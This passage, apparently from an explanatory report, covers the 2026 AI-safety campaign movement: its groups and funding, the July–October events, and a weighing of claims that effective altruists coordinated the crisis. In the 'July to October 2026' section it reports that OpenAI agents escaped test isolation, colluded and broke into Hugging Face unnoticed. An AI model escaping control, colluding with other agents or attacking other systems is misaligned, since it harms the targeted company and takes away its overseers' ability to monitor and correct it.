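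| PauseAI | Local groups, protests, letters | Groups in 17 countries | Funds until October, according to a reader of its appeal | Build a movement that makes regulation possible |
| PauseAI US | Protests, lobbying | – | About $300,000 a year, in early 2025 | Show officials that countries can agree not to build such AI |
| StopAI | Blockades, hunger strikes | – | – | Make the danger impossible to ignore |
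| Pull The Plug | Disrupting industry events | About 300 members | An anonymous donor who works in AI | Confront executives and show people they have some power |

### July to October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another escaped from a test, worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

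On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the government to slow the automation of AI research, in which AI systems increasingly design their successors. This was a much smaller request than MIRI's, since companies could go on training powerful models with people in charge. But the signers worked for the companies they wanted to restrain, so they were hard to dismiss as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

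The Center for AI Safety's network was also recruiting people who could reach a wider audience. The Irreplaceable campaign launched on 28 August and began hiring student organisers to prepare walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that the campaign offered the organisers $2,000 a week and that their duties included running a programme for online creators. One of the campaign's strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of a fellowship for AI safety communicators said the campaign had started there.

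On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher then at Anthropic, replied within minutes that Coxon was right and that he put the risk above 10% within ten years. The Los Angeles Times article *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views three days later. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies and the government to limit the pace of development together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed it within hours.

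Legislators also took up the more radical demand. In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward a bill against superintelligence, and in the United States Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a ban. Neither proposal had become law by early December. A bill from an ordinary MP rarely passes without the government's support, and the US president had promised never to "stifle" AI.

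The companies' request for a slower pace has made slight progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom was considering a special session of California's legislature to pass his recent recommendations on AI. These included a cap on the speed of automated research, but only as a possible later step.

### Organisation and events

The campaigners had made much the same argument for years before anyone in Congress proposed a ban. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, observed in its 2026 description, before the summer's events, that the public had moved on from the subject. By then *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had been in bookshops for months and ControlAI had its hundred signatures, but organisation alone had not held the public's attention.

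PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in at Hugging Face, then rose to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Coxon's resignation revealed no new accident, but he had just left one of the companies and gave people a simple account of what the earlier one meant. MIRI had offered a similar account for years, but as an outsider.

Soares noticed the same change in Washington, where he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In an interview with the magazine Intelligencer, which Mowshowitz quotes, he said that about six members of Congress came in during a meeting he had with one representative after Coxon's resignation. They asked him how much time was left and what they should do. Soares has an interest in appearing influential, but the hearings and bills of that autumn fit his account.

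Casar is the best example of the combined effect of organisation and events. Mowshowitz reports that the book had convinced Casar of the risk of extinction before July, so he already had an explanation and a remedy in mind when the agents escaped. He might otherwise have treated the break-in as an ordinary computer crime. The break-in also gave him an audience among his colleagues, few of whom would otherwise have had a reason to listen.

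Public opinion favours the campaigners, but not strongly enough to worry many politicians. Mowshowitz cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime, so those who want slower AI will rarely change their vote over it.

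The ranking may not last. Shor also found that the importance of AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, but that was the most dramatic week the subject had ever had. Interest may fall again, as it did after 2023.

### The charge of coordination

The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, alleges that effective altruists planned much of this. It describes a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown by exploiting the break-in, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. Its claim that the people involved share donors, friends and aims needs different evidence from its claim that they planned the crisis.

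The shared funding is well documented. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the employees' letter, and Encode lists the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. METR and Redwood Research, which published the first independent investigation of the break-in, came out of the same circles. Redwood has taken money from both of Encode's
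 listed supporters and from Coefficient Giving. The Stanford Review gets some details wrong. For instance, it says Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but the institute's president is Anthony Aguirre. Still, readers of the investigation had good reason to want to know about these ties.

The evidence for a planned crisis is much weaker, and most of it concerns timing. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, but people in AI safety, including Encode's general counsel, shared the post within 15 minutes. This is good evidence that Coxon prepared his announcement and probably told some allies in advance. Whistleblowers often do both, because a newspaper needs time to check their story. None of this is evidence that anyone arranged the break-in two months earlier.

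The Stanford Review also finds it suspicious that two members of Congress introduced bills on 23 July, two days after the companies' disclosure. Jay Obernolte had published a draft of his bill in June, before the agents escaped, so he only needed to revise it. Both men had taken donations connected with Anthropic, which may explain their interest in AI but not how OpenAI's agents came to attack another company. OpenAI had good reason to avoid the incident, which led to investigations and interrupted its work.

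A well-prepared network would have reacted just as quickly to a real accident as to a staged one, so the speed of the reaction doesn't show which it was. MIRI wrote publicly in January 2024 that its policy work might be useful later if there were a major AI disaster that fell short of extinction. Campaigners on many subjects prepare in the same way, and drafting a bill before an accident is not the same as causing one. To prove that the accident was staged, a critic would need evidence such as messages from before July in which people discussed provoking an incident, or payments to someone who could have set it up, and the Stanford Review presents neither.

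In *The Flood* (July 2026), Leicht made the better-founded complaint that a handful of groups with similar ideas about tactics dominate AI safety advocacy in Washington. He wants employees of AI companies, many of whom are about to become very rich, to fund a wider range of organisations, because a flood of money into a few well-known ones would invite a backlash. This can be a problem without any conspiracy, because agreement among campaigners, investigators and policy experts is less informative than it looks if the same few donors pay for them all.

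The donors' interests are mixed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied up in AI, so a halt could shrink the fortunes that pay for the campaign. But Anthropic might profit from rules that slowed its competitors more than itself. Outsiders can weigh these interests only if they know who the donors are, but Irreplaceable names none on its public pages, and Pull The Plug's main backer is anonymous.
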